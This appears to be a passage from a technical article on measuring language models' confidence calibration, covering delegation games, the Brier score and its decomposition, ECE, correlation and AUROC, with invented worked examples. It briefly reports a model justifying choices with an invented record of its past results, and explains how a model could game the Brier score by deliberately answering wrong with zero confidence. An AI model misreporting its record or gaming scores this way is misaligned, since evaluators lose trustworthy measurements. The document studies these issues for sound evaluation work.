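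In the game, the prompt showed 50 earlier questions, the model's own answers to them, and which ones a simulated teammate had got right. The model then received a new question and either answered it or delegated it to the teammate. Its goal was to maximise the team's number of right answers, so it gained nothing by sounding sure or modest. If the teammate gets 40% right, the model does best by answering whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

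A model might do well in this game by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured several surface features of each question: its subject, its length, its share of characters that aren't letters and, for the science questions, a human difficulty rating. Where a model returned token probabilities, he also had it estimate what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly. He then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things after removing what a third can explain. With a single surface feature, the formula is

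*r* = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)),

where *x* is the decision to answer, *y* is whether the model got the question right in the first test, and *z* is how easy the question looks. Suppose *x* and *y* have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with *z*. The partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, so half of the original correlation has gone.

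Many models had partial correlations above zero, but the highest across all 17 models and four question sets was about 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Neither the kind of question nor the answer format made a significant difference on average.

A second analysis, which gave higher values, replaced whether the model got the question right with the entropy of its token probabilities in the first test. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is about 0.24 bits if a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 2 bits if it gives all four 0.25. In Ackerman's results, the best model's partial correlation between entropy and its decisions was nearly 0.5. This analysis covers only the multiple-choice questions and the models that returned probabilities.

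The maximum correlation of 0.3 measures whether a model delegates the questions it gets wrong, which requires the model to have an internal signal that distinguishes right from wrong answers and to act on it. The maximum of nearly 0.5 measures only whether the model acts on its uncertainty, even where that uncertainty is misplaced. The token probabilities were a mediocre guide to correctness. Their AUROC, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 0.75. Both correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of the remaining variation they account for, which is 9% for 0.3 and 25% for 0.5.

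Some of the shortfall comes from a general preference for answering or delegating. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than they should have. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Models also changed their answers between the first test and the game on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so the first test was an imperfect measure of what they knew during the game. It is less clear why Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly. When the prompt allowed explanations, it sometimes justified its decision with an invented record of its past results.

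Surface features of a question often predicted whether a model delegated it at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Several models also misread these features, delegating factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

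The statistical control could be too weak or too strong. It can't remove the effect of a feature that Ackerman didn't measure, such as the rarity of a name in the question. But if a model bases its estimate for college-educated people on its own uncertainty, controlling for that estimate also removes some self-monitoring. The effect shrank but generally remained when models had to choose whether to delegate before answering, so it can't be explained just by possible answers competing with the word for "delegate" as the next token. GPQA and SimpleQA are public, however, so the later models may have trained on the questions, and the results don't show how the models would do on novel problems.

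### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test and is told that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. Some answers would change anyway because the prompt is different, so he measured that rate with a neutral version that tells the model its earlier answer was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 52% in the game, it achieves (52 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 40% of the possible improvement.

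The best models managed about half. Ackerman checked whether they might be choosing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these behaviors could explain. Those three were not the leaders in the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer is a separate ability from judging its chance of being right, and a calibration test needs only the latter.

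### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a model ignores the brackets in 3 # (4 # 2) and answers 19. The five methods might give these results:

| Method | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.95 | The model writes 95 after most answers |
| Token probability | 0.99 | The reasoning has already arrived at 19 |
| Repeated samples | 0.6 | Four of ten attempts respect the brackets |
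| Probe | 0.3 | The activations resemble those of earlier wrong answers |
| Choice | Answers | The teammate is right only 20% of the time |

All five could be accurate measurements of different things. The probe may detect some sign of the mistake inside the model that doesn't affect the number the model writes. The decision to answer is reasonable at any confidence above 0.2, so it is compatible with both the probe and the stated number.

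Pawitan and Holmes found disagreements of this sort in three models from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of 100 for every answer on a set of logic questions, yet often changed its answer when told to think again. The older GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers on that set and GPT-4o changed 18%, although their accuracy was similar, so how readily a model reconsiders may depend more on training than on doubt. They also asked the models for fair betting odds on another set of questions. GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time, which implies a confidence of 0.5, although it answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The models seemed to interpret the word "odds" differently, so some of the disagreement may come from the question rather than the models' confidence. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence.

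In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when a model would decline a question, even after controlling for token probabilities. The two measures therefore carry partly different information, and both are connected to what the model does.

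### Before or after the attempt

A model that gives prospective confidence, before any attempt, can judge only from the question. It can recognise the type of problem, estimate its difficulty and perhaps draw on some record of how well it usually does. This may be enough for genuine self-monitoring on a factual question, since the model either has the fact stored or it doesn't. On a novel problem, the model has no stored answer to detect and hasn't yet begun the attempt that will determine whether it succeeds.

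Retrospective confidence, which the model gives after answering, bears more directly on self-monitoring when the problems are new, because the model can take account of a step that went badly or of two methods that gave different results. However, another reader could also check the answer and any written working. A tester should therefore give a second model the same question, working and answer, and see whether it judges the answer as well as the first model did. If it does, the first model's confidence might reflect ordinary checking, which needs no special access to its own state.

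Prospective confidence is still useful for comparison. If a model's confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers no better after the attempt than before it, the attempt has not improved its assessment. In practice, though, the order may make no difference, because some reasoning models solve the problem even when the prompt asks only for their confidence.

Mei and colleagues extended retrospective confidence by having models criticise their first answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025, on GPQA, SimpleQA and a set of questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. Each model answered and gave its confidence. A new session of the same model then received the written reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer, which it was not allowed to change. The researchers compared three instructions for this second pass: to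 think about the reasoning, to find its flaws, and to find its flaws without seeing the first confidence value.

In one example, a model dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. After looking for flaws in its reasoning, the model found that it had relied on guesses about the artist's life and lowered its confidence to 20%.

On average, the neutral instruction made ECE slightly worse, while both instructions to find flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one chemistry question that all three models got wrong in the first pass, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when it was told to find flaws, or to 80% when it couldn't see its earlier number. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% under all three instructions.

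Mei and colleagues suggest that criticism helps a model recognise its mistakes, but their measures can't establish this. ECE improves if an overconfident model lowers all its numbers by the same amount, and an instruction to find flaws could easily have that effect. They don't report whether the second pass widened the gap between confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong ones. Claude was the best calibrated of the three at the start, so it had less to gain from a general reduction. Because the second session had only the written reasoning, an improvement would be evidence that the model can review a text, which is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than good calibration on the first pass.

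### A recommended procedure

A test of calibration on novel problems should use retrospective stated confidence as its main measure. It works with every model and gives a number for each attempt. The prompt could read:

> Solve the problem below. Write your final answer on a line that begins "Answer:". On the next line, after "Confidence:", write the chance that this answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 20. 0 means certainly wrong, 10 means equally likely to be right or wrong, and 20 means certainly right. If you are unsure, give your best guess.

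The tester divides the number by 20, so a rating of 14 becomes 0.7. Dai and Wang used a scale of the same length but labelled its ends "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty", which does not specify what probability a 14 represents. The wording above ties each number to a probability, and its midpoint makes 10 harder to mistake for a low mark. The tester should pilot this wording along with the problems. If more than half the answers in the pilot get the same rating, the main test will provide little information about discrimination.

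For a retrospective measure, the model must give its confidence after its answer, since a number written before the answer would be prospective. To get a separate prospective measure, the tester opens a new session, shows the problem with the instruction "Do not solve this problem", and asks on the same scale for the chance that the model would answer it correctly. The two measures should never be taken in the same session, because the model might repeat its first number.

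Every problem should have the same prompt, with no encouragement or warning about difficulty, and the same reasoning setting. Mei and colleagues found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning setting, more reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. More elaborate requests, such as asking for confidence at each step, made little difference overall for the reasoning models they tested, so a plain request is enough.

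The tester should give the model each problem in five separate sessions, at its normal temperature and without feedback, and compare each confidence with the result of that same attempt. Five attempts at each of 1,000 problems should still count as 1,000 problems when estimating the effect of chance, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The same attempts also show how consistent the model's outputs are. On problems that the model solves in some sessions and fails in others, the tester can check whether its confidence was higher when it succeeded. Cao and colleagues did not reliably find this difference.

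If the budget allows, a round of the Delegate Game on separate problems would be a good second measure. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Compared with the delegation decisions, these prospective ratings followed surface features more closely and the models' token probabilities less closely. His comparison doesn't cover retrospective confidence, which might do better.

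The tester should decide how to handle refusals before the test begins. Ackerman excluded questions that models declined to answer, which is convenient but may remove the problems on which a model recognised its limits. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems, fails 40 and declines 20. Its accuracy is 50% if refusals are excluded and 40% if they count as failures. The tester should repeat a declined problem once in a new session. If the model declines again, the tester should leave the attempt out of the main analysis and report the number of refusals at each level of difficulty.

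A second analysis can count each refusal as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, but this shouldn't be the main analysis because a model that refused every problem would appear perfectly calibrated. If a rating is missing or impossible, the tester should likewise repeat the question once and replace both the old answer and its rating with the new ones. A rating of 95 on a scale that ends at 20 probably means 95%, but if the repeat also produces an impossible rating, the tester should record it as missing and report how often this happened.

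## The Brier score and its components

A finished test leaves the tester with a long list of pairs, each made up of a stated confidence and a result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The Brier score turns the list into a single number. For *n* answers with confidences *p*<sub>i</sub> and results *y*<sub>i</sub>, it is the average squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²

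The model that correctly answered 14 to the puzzle 3 # (4 # 2), with a confidence of 0.7, adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum. If it had answered 19 with the same confidence, it would have added 0.7² = 0.49. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and a model that always states a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

Brier devised the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters would "play the system", since working out how a forecast will affect one's score can be easier than working out the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything but their real estimate. His formula added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those researchers now report for two-outcome events.

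### Why honest confidence gets the best score

Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right and states a confidence of *p*. Its answer adds (1 − *p*)² if it is right and *p*² if it is wrong, so on average it adds

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't contain *p*, so the model can't change it by stating a different number. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the model states the true probability, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

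Under some reasonable-looking scores, a model does better by overstating its confidence. Suppose the tester averaged the absolute differences between stated probabilities and outcomes, with lower scores being better. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then score 0.42 on average by stating 0.7, and 0.30 by stating 1. With squared differences, the same two statements score 0.21 and 0.30, so the model does better by stating 0.7.

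Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a stated probability that is off by 0.1 in either direction adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. An error of 0.4 adds 0.16. The score therefore mostly reflects large misjudgements, and rounding to steps of 0.05, as on the recommended scale from 0 to 20, adds at most about 0.0006.

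A language model in this test has no information about how the tester will score it, and it may not be minimising anything. Properness still matters to the tester, because it means an accurate set of confidence ratings will score worse than an inaccurate one only by chance.

### A worked example

The following results are invented. Three models attempt 40 problems, ten at each of four levels of difficulty, and all three give the same answers. Only their confidence differs. Models A and B state one number for each level, while Model C chooses between 0.85 and 0.20 problem by problem:

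| Level | Right answers out of 10 | Model A states | Model B states | Model C at 0.85 (right/wrong) | Model C at 0.20 (right/wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 8/0 | 1/1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 6/1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 3/1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1/1 | 1/7 |

At level 4, Model A's two right answers add (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and its eight wrong answers add 0.7² = 0.49 each, for a sum of 4.10. The other levels add 0.925, 2.50 and 4.00. The total is 11.525, and dividing by the 40 answers gives a Brier score of 0.288.

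The four levels add 0.90, 2.10, 2.40 and 1.60 for Model B, so its score is 7.00/40 = 0.175. Model C has 18 right and 3 wrong answers at 0.85, and 4 right and 15 wrong at 0.20. Its score is

(18 × 0.0225 + 3 × 0.7225 + 4 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.04)/40 = 0.143.

These numbers need a benchmark. The models solve 22 of the 40 problems, a base rate of 0.55. A model that couldn't tell one problem from another would do best by stating 0.55 every time, which scores 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Brier used the same benchmark for weather forecasts. The skill score measures the improvement on it:

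skill score = 1 − Brier score / 0.2475

This gives −0.16 for Model A, 0.29 for Model B and 0.42 for Model C. Model A does worse than the constant 0.55, even though its confidence falls at every step as the problems get harder.

With real data, 40 problems would be too few to rank B and C. The gap between them is 0.032, with a standard error of about 0.046. The gap of 0.113 between A and B is more convincing because it is 2.3 times its standard error. On 1,000 problems with results like these, the standard error of the gap between B and C would fall to about 0.009.

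### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, which help to explain why A does badly and why C beats B. The tester first groups together all answers with the same stated confidence. If group *k* has *n*<sub>k</sub> answers with a confidence of *P*<sub>k</sub>, a share *q*<sub>k</sub> of them are right, and the overall accuracy is *ȳ*, then

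Brier score = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*)(*P*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*)(*q*<sub>k</sub> − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

These are the reliability term, minus the resolution term, plus the uncertainty term. The formula follows from the algebra above. Each group has an average score of (*P*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)² + *q*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>k</sub>), and the average of *q*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>k</sub>) over all the groups is the uncertainty term minus the resolution term. For the invented example:

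| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1131 | 0.0725 | 0.2475 | 0.288 | −0.16 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.0725 | 0.2475 | 0.175 | 0.29 |
| Model C | 0.0001 | 0.1043 | 0.2475 | 0.143 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that it equals the improvement a tester would get by replacing each stated number with the accuracy of its group. For Model A, this means changing 0.95 to 0.9, 0.90 to 0.7, 0.80 to 0.4 and 0.70 to 0.2, which turns it into Model B and improves the score by 0.288 − 0.175 = 0.113. A large reliability term is weak evidence against self-monitoring, because a simple conversion table can correct it. The tester would have to check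 the table on other problems, since a table built from the same 40 results will always fit them.

The resolution term measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy. A and B have the same resolution because they sort the problems into the same four groups. In Siegert's terms, resolution is the gap between the base-rate score and the score after correction, 0.2475 − 0.175 = 0.0725. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance of the corrected confidence. The conversion table can't raise resolution because it changes the confidence values but not how the model sorts its answers.

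Model C separates right answers from wrong ones better than B, although it uses only two confidence values. Its answers at 0.85 are right 86% of the time and its answers at 0.20 are right 21% of the time. B's resolution comes entirely from the difference between levels, which a model could pick up from the length of a puzzle. C also separates right from wrong within a level. At level 2, six of its seven answers at 0.85 are right, compared with one of three at 0.20. This within-level separation is more relevant to self-monitoring, although it could still come from a feature of the problems that the levels don't capture.

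Resolution differs slightly from discrimination because it ignores the order of the groups. If Model B stated its numbers in reverse, with 0.2 on the easiest problems and 0.9 on the hardest, its resolution would still be 0.0725. Only the reliability term would change, rising to 0.29 and bringing the Brier score to 0.465. To check the order directly, a tester needs a measure such as AUROC or the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

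The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy. It is largest, at 0.25, when a model gets half of its answers right, and it is 0 when all are right or all are wrong. A model beats the constant benchmark only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives as the condition for a useful forecast. Model A does not meet this condition, because its resolution is 0.0725 and its reliability term is 0.1131.

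### When the three terms don't add up

The decomposition is exact only when every answer in a group, or bin, has the same stated confidence. Researchers often put a range of confidence values in one bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three terms then generally don't combine to give the actual Brier score.

Suppose a model states 0.7 on each of the ten easiest problems in the example and gets 9 right, then states 0.9 on each of the next ten and gets 7 right. Its Brier score on these 20 problems is 0.19. If the tester puts them all into a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8. The reliability and resolution terms are then 0 and the uncertainty term is 0.16, so the three terms give a total 0.03 below the actual score. Stephenson et al. account for such differences by adding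 two terms, one for the spread of confidence within each bin and one for how confidence and results vary together within it. Here they add 0.01 and 0.02.

In their own data, 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the sum of the three terms was instead up to 25% too high when they used only a few bins. They didn't determine whether binning always makes the sum too high, but the example of the 20 problems shows that it doesn't when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

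The scale from 0 to 20 makes binning unnecessary because it has only 21 possible values. Token probabilities are harder to handle because nearly every answer can have a different value. Grouping answers by identical confidence would then produce groups of one, each with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. The resolution term would reach its maximum and the reliability term would equal the whole Brier score, even if the confidence values were random.

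Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. Ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right usually don't include exactly seven right ones. On the 40 invented problems, a perfectly calibrated model with Model B's four groups would have an average reliability term of 0.0175, so B's value of exactly 0 is unrealistic. With 1,000 problems and 21 groups, the average for a perfectly calibrated model would be at most about 0.005. Chance raises the resolution term too, so small values of either term may be due to chance.

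### Comparing models with different accuracy

Raw Brier scores are not comparable between models of different accuracy, because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy. Suppose a fourth model, D, solves 38 of the 40 problems and states 0.80 every time. Its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.070, about half of Model C's, but its confidence doesn't help find its two mistakes. It scores well because its 95% accuracy lowers the uncertainty term to 0.0475. Its skill score is negative, at −0.47, because always stating 0.95 would have given a better Brier score.

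*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends this kind of scaled score for comparisons across different base rates. Scaling helps but doesn't make the comparison fair, because the scores also depend on how widely the true chances of success vary. Hoessly simulated predictions for two sets of cases, both with an average chance of 50%. In one set, the true chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the true chances were bunched nearer to 0.5, and predictions that matched them exactly had a median of 0.200. Dividing each median by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives skill scores of about 0.28 for the predictions with errors and 0.20 for the exact ones.

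The same thing can happen with two language models that each solve half of a problem set. One might solve nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, while the other has a middling chance of solving any problem. The first model can get a better skill score despite worse judgement, because its successes are easier to predict. Reporting each model's accuracy at each difficulty level at least shows when this might be happening.

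### Low scores without good calibration

Model D also shows that a low Brier score doesn't establish good calibration. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too low, while Model C, whose score is twice as high, is almost perfectly calibrated. Hoessly gives a similar medical example. Predictions of osteoporosis that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfectly calibrated predictions of who smokes had a median of 0.168. Only 7% of people had osteoporosis, compared with 26% who smoked, so most of the osteoporosis results were easy to predict.

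The Brier score also does not distinguish a consistent bias from scattered errors. In another of Hoessly's simulations, adding 0.1 to every true probability gave the same median score, 0.176, as adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. The decomposition separates the two, because a consistent bias increases the reliability term, whereas random errors mostly reduce the resolution term by grouping together cases with different true probabilities. In a language model, overconfidence by a fixed amount is easy to correct, but noisy confidence is not.

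### A perfect score for wrong answers

A model can also get a perfect Brier score of 0 without solving anything. Under Siegert's definition, a score of 0 requires only a confidence of 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one, so a model that gave nonsense answers to all 40 puzzles with a confidence of 0 would get it. The skill score would not expose this, because its formula divides by the uncertainty term, which would also be 0.

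A model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, even though the score is proper. Properness guarantees that honest confidence is best for a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. On a puzzle that it has a 50% chance of solving, an honest attempt with a confidence of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. This is a particular concern when developers use the Brier score as a training reward. It matters less in an ordinary test, where the tester asks for a solution and doesn't mention the score, but the tester should always report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

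Hoessly treats a score of 0 as a warning sign in medical work too, because real risks are rarely 0% or 100%. But a model that has checked its answer to a # puzzle in two ways may be right to state a confidence of 1. A very low score is therefore possible on easy levels, though it would be suspicious at a level where the model succeeds only half the time.

### Expected calibration error

Most research on language models reports the expected calibration error (ECE) as well as, or in place of, the Brier score. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, and bins with more answers count for more:

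ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

The expected calibration error (ECE) is similar to the reliability term but doesn't square the gaps, which makes it easier to interpret. With one bin for each stated value, Model A has an ECE of (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.29, so its confidence is off by 29 percentage points on average. The similarity to its Brier score of 0.288 is a coincidence. Model B has an ECE of 0, and Model C has an ECE of 0.009.

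ECE has no counterpart to the resolution term. The constant forecast of 0.55 has an ECE of 0, the same as Model B and slightly better than Model C, although it contains no information about which answers are right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. If Model D stated a confidence of 1 on every problem instead of 0.80, its ECE would be only 0.05, even though it would be completely certain of two wrong answers.

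For this reason, researchers often pair ECE with a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 mini extra training in stating its confidence. On grade-school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Lowering all its stated confidences could have produced much of the fall in ECE, but not the rise in AUROC.

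The choice of bins also affects ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. The model that states 0.7 where it is right 90% of the time and 0.9 where it is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2 if the two values are in separate bins and 0 if they share one. Model A's ECE is 0.29 under any binning because all its errors are in the same direction.

The choice of bins changes real results less than this, but enough to matter. Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 on the scale from 0 to 100, using ten bins. It rises to 0.095 with fifteen bins and 0.102 with twenty. The last figure is 24% higher than the first, although Dai and Wang give the difference as about 13%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports values from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidence ratings under five binning rules. Two methods of correcting the ratings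 kept the same order under all five rules, so comparisons between methods may be more trustworthy than the values themselves. ECEs from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same bins.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the bias from a fixed number of bins by adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is one of the things a test of self-monitoring has to check. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) argues that no method can reliably estimate a squared form of ECE from a limited sample without further assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence.

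With 21 possible ratings, a tester can avoid most of this by computing ECE from the same groups as the reliability term, one for each rating. Chance still raises ECE, and more noticeably than it raises the reliability term, because ECE doesn't square the gaps, and squaring makes small gaps smaller. On the 40 invented problems, a perfectly calibrated model with Model B's four groups would have an average ECE of about 0.10. With 200 problems at each of five levels and one rating per level, the average would be about 0.02, or higher if the model spread its answers over more ratings.

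## Correlation between confidence and accuracy

A correlation ignores how high a model's confidence is and measures only whether it rises and falls with success. The most direct version uses single answers. The tester lists the confidence of each answer beside its result (1 or 0) and calculates the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists, which psychologists call phi. Because the result has only two possible values, the formula reduces to

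*r* = (*m*<sub>right</sub> − *m*<sub>wrong</sub>) × √(*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)) / *s*,

where *m*<sub>right</sub> and *m*<sub>wrong</sub> are the average confidence on right and wrong answers, *ȳ* is the overall accuracy and *s* is the standard deviation of all the confidence values.

In the invented example of 40 problems, Model B's average confidence is 0.68 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.269. Its correlation is 0.293 × 0.497/0.269 = 0.54. Model A's averages are 0.88 and 0.78. This gap is about a third of B's, but so is the standard deviation of A's confidence, so A's correlation is also 0.54. Model A is badly overconfident and has a negative skill score, but the correlation doesn't reflect this. Adding 0.1 to every confidence value, or moving them all halfway towards 0.8, would leave the correlation unchanged. Model C's correlation is 0.65.

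For a perfectly calibrated model, the square of *r* equals the skill score. If answers at each confidence level are right exactly that often, the covariance between confidence and result equals the variance of confidence, so

*r*² = (variance of confidence)² / (variance of confidence × variance of results) = resolution / uncertainty.

When the reliability term is zero, *r*² equals the skill score. For Model B, both are 0.0725/0.2475 = 0.29. Model A also has an *r*² of 0.29, but its skill score is −0.16. In general, *r*² is the skill score a model would get after the best straight-line correction of its confidence, so the difference between the two is how much that correction would raise the skill score.

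A correlation of 0.54 measured on 40 problems has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.73. The usual method, Fisher's, converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) = 0.604, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(40 − 3) = 0.322, and converts the two results back to correlations. With the same correlation on 1,000 problems, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.58.

Fisher's method assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve, which a list of ones and zeros does not. Resampling avoids this assumption. The tester draws 40 problems at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates *r*. The tester does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The tester should keep all five attempts at a problem together in each draw, and use the same draws for both models when comparing two.

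### Averages across difficulty levels

Some testers instead calculate the model's average confidence and its accuracy at each difficulty level, then correlate the two across levels. In the example, this gives exactly 1 for Model B and 0.99 for both A and C.

These values are much higher than the correlations for single answers because averaging removes the differences between problems at the same level. Model C loses the most from this, since its advantage is in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at the same level, and it comes out slightly below B. The level averages are useful for checking that confidence falls as problems get harder, but a correlation of 0.99 between them doesn't mean the model can identify which of its answers are wrong. Each correlation also uses only four points, and a model that ordered the four levels at random would get the order right one time in 24.

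When a paper reports a high correlation between confidence and accuracy, the reader should check whether each data point is a single answer or an average over many answers.

### AUROC

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counting as half. The 22 right and 18 wrong answers in the example make 396 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 283 pairs and the two are equal in 70, so its AUROC is (283 + 35)/396 = 0.80. Model A has the same AUROC because its confidence scores rank the problems in the same order. Model C's AUROC is (270 + 57)/396 = 0.83.

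AUROC has an advantage over the correlation because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Fleming and Lau's guide for psychologists, *How to measure metacognition* (2014), warns that a general tendency towards high or low ratings distorts the correlation, phi. Suppose a model gets 100 answers right and 100 wrong and rates each one "sure" or "unsure". With a strict standard, it rates 84 right answers and 50 wrong ones "sure", and phi is 0.36. With a looser standard, it rates 98 right answers and 84 wrong ones "sure", and phi falls to 0.24. The same internal signal could produce both results with different cut-offs.

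AUROC solves this problem only if the model uses enough of the confidence scale. It also falls, from 0.67 to 0.57, when the model uses just two ratings. This matters because language models tend to repeat the same few numbers.

### How rising difficulty creates correlation

Models A and B set their confidence using only a problem's level, yet their AUROC of 0.80 is close to Model C's 0.83. This is because 326 of the 396 pairs compare answers from different levels, and a model can usually order those correctly by giving harder levels lower confidence. The other 70 pairs compare answers from the same level, and A and B always give both answers the same confidence.

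| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, single answers | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Correlation, level averages | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, level 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, level 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, level 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, level 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, all same-level pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

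A test that ranges from easy to hard problems gives a good correlation between confidence and accuracy for any model whose confidence falls as problems get harder. The size of the correlation depends on the spread of difficulty the tester chooses. With 200 problems at each of five levels and accuracies of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, a calibrated model whose confidence depends only on the level gets a correlation of 0.57 and an AUROC of 0.82. If the accuracies ran from 60% to 40% in steps of 5 points, it would get a correlation of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.58. Reports of a pooled AUROC should also give this level-only value, calculated from the accuracies, because a model can reach 0.82 in the first design without distinguishing between problems at the same level.

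Psychologists ran into the same problem with people. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes an extreme case in which half the trials are impossible, so people guess and get 50% right, and the other half are so easy that they get 100% right. If people reported low confidence on every impossible trial and high confidence on every easy one, their AUROC would be 0.83, even if they had no idea which of their guesses were right.

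To measure the effect in real data, they reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch and rated their confidence. The program adjusted the contrast throughout to keep accuracy near 71%. AUROC was 0.034 higher and phi 0.047 higher across all trials than across only those at each person's most frequent contrast, although task performance did not differ. The increase remained when they compared equal numbers of trials. The effects are small, but the contrasts were fairly similar, whereas a set of problems on which accuracy runs from 90% to 10% mixes trials that differ much more in difficulty.

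### Comparing answers at the same level

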